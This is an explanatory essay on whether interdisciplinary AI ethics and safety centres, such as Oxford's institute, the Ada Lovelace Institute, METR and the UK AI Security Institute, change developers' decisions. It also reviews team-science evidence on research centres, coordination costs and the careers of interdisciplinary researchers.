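# Do interdisciplinary AI ethics and safety centres change what gets built?

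## What the centres are and what would count as influence

An interdisciplinary AI ethics or safety centre is a standing research organisation, with its own budget and leadership, that brings together people from several disciplines to study the risks and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). They are usually computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Ethics centres mostly work on fairness, privacy, accountability and the use of AI in public life. Safety centres mostly work on misuse, such as AI help with cyber-attacks, and on whether people can keep control of very capable systems. The distinction is loose. Universities, governments and donors have set up such centres since the mid-2010s.

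Few of these centres build large AI models themselves. According to Stanford University figures reported in Times Higher Education's *Academic minds ‘vital’ as fears grow over ‘out of control’ AI* (2023), academics produced three significant machine-learning models in 2022, while industry produced 32. Any effect a centre has therefore comes mostly through the decisions of governments and of developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that build and release AI models or products. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued in the same article that if universities did not do this work, policy would come from focus groups, government departments or the arbitrary choices of companies. That is a reason to want such centres, but whether they change anything is a separate, empirical question.

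### Four kinds of centre

The centres differ mainly in who funds them and whom they answer to. The Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford opened in 2021 with money from the Blackstone financier Stephen Schwarzman, whose 2019 gift Times Higher Education put at £150 million. That sum is not a research budget, as the institute has its headquarters in a humanities building that bears his name. The institute belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, and its researchers work across philosophy, law, social science and computer science. Its stated aims, in *About the Institute*, include helping to design rules for AI with government and industry, and bringing ethics into technology at the earliest stages of development. It takes as its precedent medical ethics, to which philosophers made a major contribution some forty years ago.

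A national institute serves a whole country's researchers. Britain has the Alan Turing Institute and the newer Responsible AI UK, which is closer to a network than an institute. Both get their largest share of money from UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder, and draw on academics from many universities. Reviewers found the Turing Institute to be on the right trajectory after a turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The leaders of Responsible AI UK want to have more effect on present problems while preparing for future ones. UK RAi (2025) set out plans to work more with policymakers and the public, and to hold an annual meeting on the responsible use of AI in critical national infrastructure.

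Independent non-profits sit outside both universities and government. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 and gave it £5 million over five years, according to the foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*. The institute's *Our funders* also lists the Health Foundation, the philanthropic group Luminate and the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Because the council is a public body, the institute's independence from government has to mean that government does not direct its work. Its staff gather evidence, bring together people who would not otherwise meet, and try to change policy and practice. Its *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) sets the aim of making data and AI "work for people and society".

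METR, a non-profit that measures what advanced AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, is a more technical example and perhaps borderline interdisciplinary. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

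The fourth kind is the government testing body. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff from industry, universities and non-profits, and policy staff with backgrounds in national security and the Prime Minister's office, according to the Institute's *About* page. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and focused it more on threats to national security, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Its main job is to tell governments what advanced AI can do, but it also says it wants "to affect how AI is developed". Its American counterpart, the Center for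 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a division of the Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### From a finding to a product

The direct path from research to product has four steps: a centre publishes a finding, somebody at a developer learns of it, a decision changes as a result, and the product changes. Any step can fail. The engineer who reads the paper may have no say over the product, or managers may approve a fix and drop it when the release date gets close. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all findings reach a developer, half of those change a decision, and half of those decisions survive until release. Then one finding in eight reaches a product. A centre can do well at each step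 and still have little effect on products.

Testing bodies shorten this path. Staff at the AI Security Institute examine leading models before release and work with the companies on safety-related decisions, so the developer learns of a problem before the public, which may never learn of it. METR's *Why donate?* describes a similar arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Access of this kind probably makes influence more likely, but it also makes influence harder for outsiders to check, because the conversation that changed a decision may leave no public trace.

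There are indirect routes as well, and they may matter more.

A student who trains at a centre may join a developer and bring a habit of asking certain questions. People also move the other way. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time posts to become the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Someone with that history knows how decisions get made inside a company but may also bring the company's outlook, so a career move is evidence of contact but not of who influenced whom.

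Tools and benchmarks can influence what gets built without anyone having to read a paper. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models, so a developer who wants a good score has a reason to work on whatever it measures. The AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running such tests. In the United States, the public body CAISSI worked through a private company's product. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI released DualChem in partnership with CAISSI. The benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

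A centre can influence even developers who have never heard of it by helping to shape the law. Staff of the Ada Lovelace Institute say they helped to shape the European Union's AI Act. Technical standards are part of this route too. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, told Times Higher Education that a regulator can certify an aircraft as fit to fly only because manufacturers can show that parts and processes meet set standards. Public pressure is the least direct route. A centre draws attention to a practice, journalists and campaigners take it up, and the company finds the practice too damaging to continue.

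### Influence, counterfactual, contribution and capture

Influence here means a change in a developer's or government's decision that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without a centre's work. If a company does what a centre recommended but would have done it anyway, that does not count. Influence is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the centre.

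It is a weaker claim to say that a centre contributed to a change, as one of several causes, than to say that it was the sole cause. Strategists at the Ada Lovelace Institute claim only that their work can contribute to change "alongside the work of others".

A recent case shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a policy position. On 30 November 2026 the UK's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI and put forward four principles: control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and AI for good. The day before, he had received a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he read the committee their warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. According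 to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited the institute, as well as his talks with the AI companies and with other leaders. Liam Byrne, the MP who had questioned him, remarked that the principles echoed a report he and his colleagues had published a fortnight earlier.

The institute surely contributed. But Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of his agenda for the G20, the group of large economies. A letter that arrived in late November cannot explain that promise, though the institute's earlier advice might. Perhaps the statement would have come anyway, in vaguer words and with less authority, but nobody outside the government can say. No product had changed, and Burnham himself described the principles as the start of a conversation.

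Capture is influence in the opposite direction, where what a centre studies, reports or leaves unsaid shifts to suit the interests of whoever funds it or gives it access. Industry funding is the familiar worry, but access can have the same effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims about AI systems still rest on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. Assessors who hope to be chosen again have a reason to word their findings gently, though this does not prove that any have done so.

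Government money brings a similar problem. CAISSI officials were asked to report informally to the White House, and critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings might be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry, ABC News reported in November 2026. Others thought that closeness to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. By then CAISSI had stopped publishing its research. Capture could explain this, but so could being a small office that has lost staff and has no permanent leader.

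Capture also distorts the measurement of influence. If a centre drifts towards recommending what companies already mean to do, a simple count of adopted recommendations will rise even though the centre's influence in the strict sense has fallen.

### An invented case: the fairness test

Suppose that in March 2024 a university centre publishes a test for software that sorts job applications. The test compares how often the software rejects qualified applicants from different groups, and the software fails if the gap is more than five percentage points. In March 2026 a company that sells such software starts running the test before every release. The first run shows a gap of eight points, and engineers retrain the model to close it. The centre's director presents this as proof of influence, but there are at least three other explanations.

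| Why the company adopted the test | Evidence that would point to it | What would probably have happened without the paper |
|---|---|---|
| It was already working on fairness checks | Plans, job adverts or code for such checks from before March 2024 | A similar check at about the same time, perhaps with another threshold |
| A regulator asked | A letter or draft rule shortly before the change; rivals in the same country change at the same moment, while versions sold abroad stay as they were | The same change, with whatever test the regulator would accept |
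| A customer asked | A contract or tender that demands a fairness check; that customer's version changes first | The same change, with whatever test the customer would accept |
| The centre's paper did it | Messages and minutes in which staff give the paper as their reason; no earlier plan and no outside request | No check, or a much later one |

Some of the evidence that looks strongest cannot show whether the paper or a regulator led the company to check for fairness. The company's documentation may cite the paper, and its code may contain the centre's five-point threshold. But a company under orders from a regulator would also look for a ready-made test, find the centre's and cite it. A citation therefore helps explain only why the company chose this particular check, not why it checked at all. Interviews help, though people asked two years later may prefer to remember being persuaded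 by the paper, even if a regulator forced them.

The explanations can also overlap. The regulator may have read the paper, in which case the centre's influence came through the law, and the same four questions apply to the regulator's decision. Or the company may have planned its own check for March 2027, and the paper brought it forward by a year. That counts as influence, because the definition includes changes that would otherwise have come later. If 40,000 qualified applicants from the worse-treated group pass through the software each year, a year's delay in closing an eight-point gap would mean 3,200 extra wrong rejections.

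### Why outputs are not influence

Publications, events and press mentions are outputs, meaning things a centre produces or attracts. They belong to the first step on the path, or at most the second, and can increase without changing any developer's decisions. The National Academies' *Evaluating Outcomes of Interdisciplinary Research and Teaching* gives the example of a programme to reduce unemployment, where the number of people who take part is an output and the number who get jobs as a consequence is the outcome. Centres tend to report outputs because those are the figures they have. The ai@cam *annual report 2026* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, counts 29 collaborative projects in a year. It also mentions a tool for summarising evidence that government chief scientists have helped to test, which comes closer to a decision, though a test does not show that any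 decision changed. The useful results of basic research are too unpredictable to measure directly each year, as the National Academies acknowledge, so an annual report is a poor place to look for them.

Few researchers have tried to measure influence in the strict sense. The relevant evidence consists of comparisons of centres with ordinary grants; career studies; surveys and interviews at companies; traces of research in patents, code, company documents and law; trials of ethics review inside projects; before-and-after studies of companies that outsiders scored or tested; official reviews and histories of single centres; and studies of who pays.

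## Comparisons of research centres with ordinary grants

A funder who wants research on a problem can set up a centre or give individual researchers grants for separate projects. A centre is worth the extra complication only if it produces something the separate grants would not. Researchers in team science, the study of how research groups organise themselves and what makes them productive, have tried to find out whether centres do this. Their evidence comes from medicine, ecology and general science funding, not AI.

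### Tobacco research centres and matched grants

In 1999 the National Cancer Institute, a US government funder, launched a programme of Transdisciplinary Tobacco Use Research Centers because smoking researchers seemed to be retreating into separate disciplines and producing fewer breakthroughs. Each centre had to run at least three main projects, each about the size of an ordinary grant. It also had to train researchers, pay for small pilot studies, provide shared services such as statistics and administration, and work with the other centres.

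*Assessing the Value of Team Science* (Hall, Stokols and colleagues, 2012) compared six of these centres, which had 39 main projects between them, with grants won by individual investigators in the same field. It was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the groups were similar but not randomly assigned. The team drew candidates from a database of US health research grants, and tobacco scientists kept those that matched the centres' projects in length, timing, scope and topic. One comparison group held 21 long grants, which ran for ten years as the centres did. The other held 39 short grants, mostly of five years, which matched the centre projects in length and dates. The team counted the papers that acknowledged each grant over a period of up to ten years, and recorded the number of co-authors and the journals' impact factors, which measure how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

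| | Six centres (39 projects) | 21 long grants | 39 short grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in year 2 | 6 | 28 | 9 |
| Papers in year 3 | 31 | 21 | 15 |
| Papers over ten years | 579 | 359 | 251 |
| Average co-authors per paper | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Average journal impact factor | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Papers per project per year | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| Projects with no papers | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The centres began slowly. Hall and colleagues put this down to start-up work that a single grant does not need, such as setting up shared services, agreeing on goals and finding a common language across disciplines. Data from the centres' first three years showed trouble with conflicts, unproductive meetings and staff turnover. By the third year the centres were publishing more than either group of grants, and by the fifth their running total had passed that of the long grants, at 161 papers to 128.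 After ten years they had published 61% more than the long grants and more than twice as much as the short ones. (The paper puts the first gap at about 40%, which is right only as a share of the centres' own total.)

The journals' impact factors were about the same in all three groups. This is weak evidence on whether the quality of the research differed, because an impact factor describes a journal rather than the papers in it, and because tobacco researchers, as Hall and colleagues point out, have an established set of specialist journals.

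The centres' lead over the long grants disappears when the two are compared per project. The share of projects that beat the overall average did not differ significantly between the groups either. The totals and the per-project rates diverge because the ten-year total includes papers from pilot studies, shared services and joint work between centres, which Hall and colleagues left out of the per-project figures. A rough calculation suggests that these activities produced about 200 of the centres' 579 papers. Of the 39 centre projects, 33 ran for five years and six for ten, and at 1.66 papers a year those 225 project-years would have produced about 370 papers. The long grants ran for 210 grant-years, which at 1.70 papers a year accounts for nearly all of their 359 papers.

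A centre project had a budget like that of an ordinary grant, but the centre also received funds for training, pilots and shared services. Hall and colleagues did not match the groups on total spending, so their study cannot show that centres produce more research per dollar. At the long grants' rate, 200 papers would take about 120 grant-years, or a dozen more ten-year grants. The centres therefore had no advantage in papers if their extra money would have paid for a dozen such grants, but a large one if it would have paid for only four or five.

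The averages also don't show that output was less consistent among the ordinary grants. Two long grants led by the same researcher raised that group's average from 1.09 to 1.70. A quarter of the short grants produced no papers, compared with only one centre project. Hall and colleagues suggest this was because more people were watching the centre projects. Their leaders had to present results at meetings twice a year, and the funder made site visits and held a formal review midway.

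Selection may explain part of this. The long grants had won renewal, and reviewers tend to renew grants that have already produced papers. The centres were also a selected group, since the programme supported eight and the comparison covers only the six with unbroken funding from 1999 to 2009. Neither group gives a fair picture of what a funder can expect from a new award. Six of the ten authors also worked at the National Cancer Institute, which had paid for the centres, although they did publish the per-project result, which is unfavourable to their programme.

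The slow start is probably the most important finding for AI. Computer scientists and lawyers at a new AI centre also have to develop a shared vocabulary, and a delay of two or three years matters more in a field where a developer can release several models in that time. The steadiness may also apply to AI centres, because it seems to come from meetings and reviews rather than anything specific to tobacco. The paper totals are a poorer guide, because an AI centre that tests unreleased models may be unable to publish much of what it learns.

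### Productive people and productive centres

Comparisons like this one can mislead because centres do not recruit at random. If the professors who join a centre were already writing five papers a year while their colleagues wrote three, a researcher who compared the two groups afterwards would wrongly credit the centre with the extra two papers a year.

Biancani, Dahlander and colleagues (2018), in *Superstars in the making?*, tried to separate the two effects. They followed Stanford University's faculty from 1993 to 2014 and examined how a person's weak or strong ties to interdisciplinary centres in one year related to what that person did in the next. They found both effects. The centres attracted people who were already productive, and those people then became even more active. This increase was larger than the increase associated with departments or with older ways of crossing disciplines,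 such as joint appointments.

Biancani and colleagues measured an unusually broad range of outcomes. Earlier studies had mostly counted papers and grants, although universities had set up the centres partly to reach the media and private industry. This study added inventions, students taught, doctoral students and postdocs advised, media mentions, awards, sources of funding and a person's position in the university's network of collaborators. Media mentions and inventions come closer than papers to measuring influence outside the university. But media attention does not itself change a product, and an invention that a university records may never be used.

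The order of events does not fully rule out selection. A professor whose project is about to succeed has good reason to join a centre that year, and the next year's rise in papers and press coverage would then have happened anyway. The result also comes from a single university with close ties to the technology industry, and its president's office helped pay for the research. An AI centre at a university with fewer companies nearby might attract the recruits without producing the inventions.

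Studies elsewhere give more mixed results. *Encouraging Innovation* (2022) examined a university's internal funding for interdisciplinary teams and found that the faculty who won it were as likely as others to be "superstars". So how much a programme selects for success seems to depend on how it admits people. *Faculty publication productivity, collaboration, and grants velocity* (2008) compared the CVs of scientists in a multidisciplinary centre programme ordered by the US Congress with those of scientists outside it. The centre members collaborated more and so published more papers, but they won grants more slowly, which may have cancelled the gain. Perhaps they needed grants less while the centre was funding them. Even so, a centre that slows its members' grants will have trouble when its own money runs out.

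### The cost of working across universities

Coordination costs are the time and effort it takes for people in different places or fields to work together. An AI ethics centre would seem to have high costs of both kinds, and the evidence suggests that being in different places matters more than being in different fields.

Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, examined 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. They published a fuller version in 2005. Researchers reported as many good outcomes from projects whose leaders came from more disciplines as from other projects. Projects whose leaders came from more universities were less well coordinated, and researchers reported fewer good outcomes from them. Bringing the researchers together in person only partly reduced this loss. Judging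 by these reports, collaborating across disciplines at one university may work better than collaborating across universities in a single discipline.

*Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations* (Cummings and Kiesler, 2007) examined 491 projects to find out why those with more universities produced less. The outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. The most successful projects had clearly divided responsibility for tasks and deliberately passed knowledge between investigators. Projects with more universities did less of this.

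The study then used mediation analysis to test whether projects involving more universities did worse because they were less well coordinated. It first estimated how far outcomes fell as universities were added, then included coordination in the calculation. Projects with equal coordination did about equally well however many universities they involved, which suggests that the loss came through coordination. This is encouraging because a centre can change how it divides its work more easily than where its members live. But capable leaders may both coordinate well and choose promising projects, and a survey cannot separate the effects of the two.

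Collaborations also benefit when members have worked together before. NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, a reading list from an American centre for evolutionary biology, summarises a later analysis by Cummings and Kiesler of 3,911 pairs of collaborators from these projects. Pairs who had already worked together had stronger working ties, and distance and disciplinary differences harmed them less. This is a reason to prefer a standing centre to a consortium that dissolves after one grant, since people in a standing centre have time to build these working relationships.

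*Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013) measured the papers and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less when the group spanned more disciplines or more institutions. This does not quite contradict the study of 62 projects, which relied on the researchers' own reports and did not test whether the effect of mixing disciplines depends on group size. A mix of disciplines that works in a small group may become a burden in a larger one.

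In a review of the field in *Science Policy Research Report*, Cummings (2018) imagines an official with $1.5 million left, who can fund one team of 15 scientists or three teams of five. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to one another, which makes 105 pairs in the team of 15 but only 30 across the three teams of five. If the members can work more or less independently, Cummings expects the large team to publish more, because it can divide the labour. If they must combine different disciplines, institutions or tasks, he expects more from the three small teams. Most AI ethics work is of this second kind, because a legal argument about a model is of little use if the lawyer has misunderstood how the model works.

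Cummings found no study of science teams with strong evidence that team size caused the results, and he graded his own surveys of 62 and 491 projects as weak evidence. Most large studies define a team as the people who wrote a paper together, so they miss teams that published nothing. His review leaves out research centres, which are larger and last longer than the teams he considers. He also reports that when reviewers had rated proposals as equally good, the panels that made the final choice tended to fund those with more people and more universities, which are the hardest to coordinate.

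This applies most directly to national bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute and Responsible AI UK, which should expect these costs because their researchers are spread over many universities. A network may still be the right choice if its purpose is to reach many researchers or to stop a single university from dominating the field. But its budget should then cover coordination, and someone must be responsible for it.

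Synthesis centres offer another way to deal with distance, by bringing people together for short periods. The first opened in the United States in 1995 to combine existing findings in ecology. A group of six to 20 scientists and practitioners meets at the centre for several days at a time over two or three years, and works remotely between meetings. Hackett, Leahey and colleagues (2021), in *Do synthesis centers synthesize?*, compared 1,526 papers from two such centres with about 397,000 others, mostly from leading journals in the same fields. The centres' papers had received about twice as many citations (83 on average, against 43), and the gap remained substantial after the researchers allowed for the numbers of authors, institutions and references.

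To see whether the centres had really combined ideas, Hackett and colleagues used software to sort the words of titles, abstracts and keywords into 152 topics. The centres' papers covered slightly more topics, 6.8 on average against 6.2, and balanced them more evenly. But the topics lay closer together than in other papers. The groups were joining neighbouring subjects, not distant ones. Across the whole sample, moreover, papers that mixed topics more received fewer citations, other things being equal. An AI centre that puts philosophers beside machine-learning engineers is attempting a longer jump than the ecologists made, and its best work may go uncited in either field. (The working groups also had to win their places, as a science advisory board chose among competing proposals, so some of the citation lead may again come from selection.)

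### Arrangements inside a centre

Counting papers does not show why one centre works and another does not. For *The Patterning of Collaborative Behavior and Knowledge Culminations in Interdisciplinary Research Centers*, Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland (2019) interviewed 53 active members of three centres at one American university, which they called the Biotech, Environmental and Premature Birth Centers. The members repeatedly mentioned the fit between the centre's mission and their own interests, the layout of the building, and who led the projects.

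The Biotech Center had its own building with open laboratories and a coffee shop, and half of its interviewees named the coffee shop as a place where collaborations began. The Environmental Center's building also had a coffee shop, but nobody there mentioned it in this way. Its members complained of long corridors, frosted glass and too few staircases, and one felt that half his colleagues were in "a totally different universe". A layout in which people kept running into each other helped, but sharing a building was evidently not enough by itself. The Environmental Center made up for its building through old friendships between its founders, an advantage that may fade as new people join.

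The Premature Birth Center had no building and relied on weekly meetings. It recruited experts in genetics, immunology and data analysis, many of whom had never worked on premature birth. Some doubted the whole approach, and some left. It was also the only one of the three centres that had to show its funder continuous progress. At first this pushed researchers back into their own laboratories and disciplines, because familiar work produced papers fastest. The directors then began collecting findings from each specialist and writing the joint papers themselves, which worked but left the centre dependent on a few leaders.

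The centres also differed in who combined the disciplines. At the Environmental Center, professors wrote papers together, each supplying a part that the others could not have done, and usually produced a new way of framing a problem. At the Biotech Center, students and postdocs worked for long periods in several laboratories and led many of the projects. One student who moved between two laboratories helped turn a $500,000 table-top microscope into a handheld device, and the professors were starting a company based on it.

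Of the three results, this one is the most suggestive about what gets built. It fits the idea that people trained in both fields bring knowledge into products better than committees of specialists do. An AI centre could copy the arrangement by having a law student work for a year among engineers who test models. But Biotech's members came from fields where making medical products was already normal, so their field may explain their success more than the way they worked. The centre directors also suggested many of the interviewees, and people who had lost interest were less likely to be among them.

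A smaller study, *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014), supports part of this. It found that membership of one centre had a clear effect on collaboration and a moderate one on publishing in new fields. The researchers interviewed the members who had changed most, who credited organised leadership, a good atmosphere, small sub-groups and the chance to work with people they would not otherwise have met. The interviews therefore left out any members for whom the same arrangements had failed.

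The National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025) puts more weight on management than on buildings. Its committee favours choosing members based on an analysis of the task, building a shared language early, writing a team charter, managing the project systematically and regularly reviewing what went well and badly. It also wants funders to pay for travel, meetings and team members who are not scientists, and universities to provide administrative staff. It recommends better technology for teams whose members work in different places. The committee warns that most of this advice comes from studies of teams in general, and that not every practice suits every team. Gill (2025) noted in *Bridging Recommendations from the NASEM Team Science Report and CRA/CCC Best Practices* that guidance from the Computing Community Consortium, a US body for computing researchers, agrees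 with the committee's, though this agreement between advisers adds no new evidence.

The evidence on training suggests caution about quick solutions. The National Academies describe a workshop of two half-days for interdisciplinary faculty teams. Afterwards, participants rated themselves readier to collaborate and trusted each other more, but their roles, goals and procedures were no clearer than before. These are much like the factors that Cummings and Kiesler found to matter, which were who does what and how knowledge passes between researchers. In another study, early-career researchers who attended an "innovation lab" intended to submit more grant proposals, but differed little or not at all from other researchers in their attitudes to collaboration and their output.

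A charter cannot fix every problem a centre faces. In *Organization Theory and New Ways of Working in Science* (2011), Cummings and Kiesler observe that university centres typically cannot hire permanent faculty and rely on temporary funding, while disciplinary departments keep the power. Those departments also decide promotions, and interdisciplinary work can count against a researcher. A government body such as the AI Security Institute avoids many of these problems because it can set its own priorities for the people it hires, but it depends on ministers.

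### Papers, grants and products

Even the better studies measure outcomes only distantly related to developers' decisions. The National Academies note that research on science teams focuses on data already in archives, such as publications, patents and grants. Cummings and Kiesler counted new tools but did not track who used them. Studies of the US Engineering Research Centers come closer to those decisions because researchers could question the companies involved.

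About a quarter of the groups at ecology's first synthesis centre dealt with conservation practice or policy, and these groups included policy experts. According to Hackett and colleagues, the centre's groups helped to develop marine protected areas around California's Channel Islands and informed the US Congress about the decline of honeybees. The people who would use the findings had helped to produce them, which may influence practice more reliably than publishing and waiting. An AI centre could similarly involve a developer's engineers or a regulator's staff in a project from the start, though this would put its independence at some risk. But these are selected successes, and Hackett and colleagues do not report how many policy groups had no effect or whether ordinary grants would have led to the same protected areas.

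The tobacco comparison has the same gap. Hall and colleagues linked 579 papers to the centres that had funded them, but did not examine whether any of the papers influenced a clinic, a company or a law.

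## Career studies: what interdisciplinary researchers are rewarded for

Universities count papers when they decide whom to hire and promote, but an interdisciplinary centre may want other work from its staff, such as a test that a developer can run before each release or a quick reply to a draft regulation. A department filling a permanent post will look mainly for papers in its own discipline. A researcher on a three-year contract who spends six months getting a fairness test to work with a company's software has done what the centre wanted, but may have published one fewer paper as a result.

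Sociologists and economists who study this problem mostly compare researchers whose work crosses disciplines with researchers who stay within one. Their results therefore bear more on the career penalty for crossing disciplines than on the penalty for helping a company or a regulator.

### Fewer papers, more citations

Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015), in *Prominent but Less Productive*, studied 854 scientists who belonged to 52 American research centres. Companies paid part of the centres' costs and took an interest in their topics, so the centres resemble AI centres that want to work with developers. The team collected about 32,000 articles the scientists had published up to 2005 and counted citations to them up to 2010.

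Each paper's score depended on the fields in its reference list and was calculated as 1 − Σ *s*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of references in field *i* and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields *i* and *j*. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on how often other papers cite both fields. The sum covers every pairing of fields, including each field with itself. If half of a paper's references are to machine learning and half to statistics, and the two fields have a similarity of 0.8, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 × 0.8), or 0.10. If the second half are instead to moral philosophy, which has a similarity of 0.1 to machine learning, the score is 0.45.

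Each scientist's interdisciplinarity score was the average over all their papers. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018), which summarises the published version of the study, reports that a score 0.10 higher went with 9.6% fewer papers over a career and 6.2% more citations. In the 2015 draft, scientists at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity published 24 papers and received 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for those at the 20th. When the team allowed for the citations that the missing papers would have earned, the overall effect on citations became slightly negative. Individual scientists also published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary, so the lower output does not simply reflect differences between scientists.

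Scientists who joined distant fields within a single paper published less, while those who wrote some papers in one field and some in another published more than others. Leahey and her co-authors attribute the drop to the time it takes to learn another field and to work with people trained in it. The drop was smaller for scientists who kept the same collaborators. In a survey that covered 68 of the papers, teams that wrote the more interdisciplinary papers reported less clear and more difficult communication, although with so few papers the differences were only marginally significant.

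They found little sign that journals were to blame. In a comparison of 711 articles from two journals, review took no longer for interdisciplinary papers, and preprints later published in a journal were if anything more interdisciplinary than those that were not. The first test is weak because the two journals had similar average scores, 0.64 and 0.59.

Leahey and colleagues also compared papers from the five years before each centre opened with papers from the five years after. They found no evidence that membership reduced the drawbacks of interdisciplinary work or brought it more citations.

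It is less certain that interdisciplinary researchers gain citations than that they publish fewer papers. *The interdisciplinarity dilemma* (Fontana, Iori and colleagues, 2022) compared each researcher's papers with one another, using 23,926 articles by 6,105 researchers at the University of Florida. Papers that cited more disciplines tended to receive more citations, but papers that cited disciplines further apart from each other tended to receive fewer, and from a narrower range of fields. A paper that combines machine learning and moral philosophy draws on two disciplines that are far apart.

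Many staff at ethics centres come from the humanities, where interviews are the only evidence on productivity. Leahey and a colleague spoke to 18 tenured academics in English, history and philosophy who had won a year's fellowship to train in another discipline. Fourteen said the work took more time, and eight said they had published less as a result. Eleven complained of a lack of support, though only three mentioned a lack of money. One philosopher, who had taught himself a branch of mathematics, said his publication record looked as though he "went into a coma or something". Such a gap is riskier for a philosopher on a fixed-term contract at an AI centre than for these tenured academics.

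### Who leaves and who does well later

Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024), in *Slow convergence*, followed 154,021 people who earned PhDs in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. They measured how many of the references in each person's earliest papers lay outside the paper's main discipline, and treated a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped by year eight. It took more than 20 years for half of the moderately interdisciplinary to stop. (The most disciplinary quarter also left sooner than those in the middle, so narrowness carries a risk too.)

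A scientist who has done a postdoc comes up for tenure, the decision on a permanent post, at about eight years, and Berkes and his co-authors suspect that departments' criteria push people out. But their definition cannot distinguish a failed career from a move to a company that does not publish. That may matter little in biomedical research, but it matters a great deal in AI, because a researcher who leaves a centre for a developer and never publishes again may be the one with the most effect on what gets built.

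Among those who stayed, researchers who began with interdisciplinary work became more specialised, especially in their first few years, while those who began in one discipline branched out as they grew older.

People who get through the early years may do better than specialists in funding. *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better performance in funding* (Sun, Livan and colleagues, 2021) used records of 44,419 grants from Britain's seven research councils. The study classed investigators as interdisciplinary if at least two councils had funded them, and paired each with a similar investigator funded by only one. Among 958 pairs, the interdisciplinary investigators published about as many papers per project but received fewer citations. Both findings contradict Leahey and colleagues. Part of the reason may be that the study counted citations for only five years, and interdisciplinary papers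 tend to be cited late.

The team then matched 709 pairs of investigators on their records up to 2010 and compared their funding from 2011 to 2018. The interdisciplinary investigators won more grants, and larger ones. Sun and colleagues call them possible "late bloomers", but the team had no data on rejected proposals, so these investigators may have applied more often. These investigators had also already won money from two councils, which many young researchers never manage. The long-run advantage is probably real for people like them, but it does little for someone whose contract ends in year three.

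### How hiring panels and journals judge the work

In 2011, *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research* noted that qualitative studies gave a strong impression of bias against interdisciplinary work in peer review, but that quantitative studies had not firmly confirmed it. Larger datasets have since shown that whether this bias appears depends on who is judging the work.

Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, examined 32,977 people who had obtained tenure-track posts at 355 American universities. They scored each person's doctoral papers for interdisciplinarity in much the same way as Leahey's team. A score 0.1 higher was associated with lower odds of a first post at a top-5% university, by 10.5% in the social sciences and up to 13.1% in the life and earth sciences. A drop in odds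 of this size would reduce a candidate's chance from 10% to about 9%. Mathematics and computing showed no such disadvantage overall, but graduates of the highest-ranked universities in those fields did face one. An AI centre's political scientists may therefore run a greater career risk than its computer scientists.

Professors at the top universities were themselves less interdisciplinary, and tended to hire people whose work resembled their own. Yet the interdisciplinary researchers these universities did hire published more in the long run. Perhaps the universities undervalue such researchers, or perhaps they hired only exceptional ones. The study also cannot show how many interdisciplinary PhDs failed to find a tenure-track post, because everyone in its data had found one.

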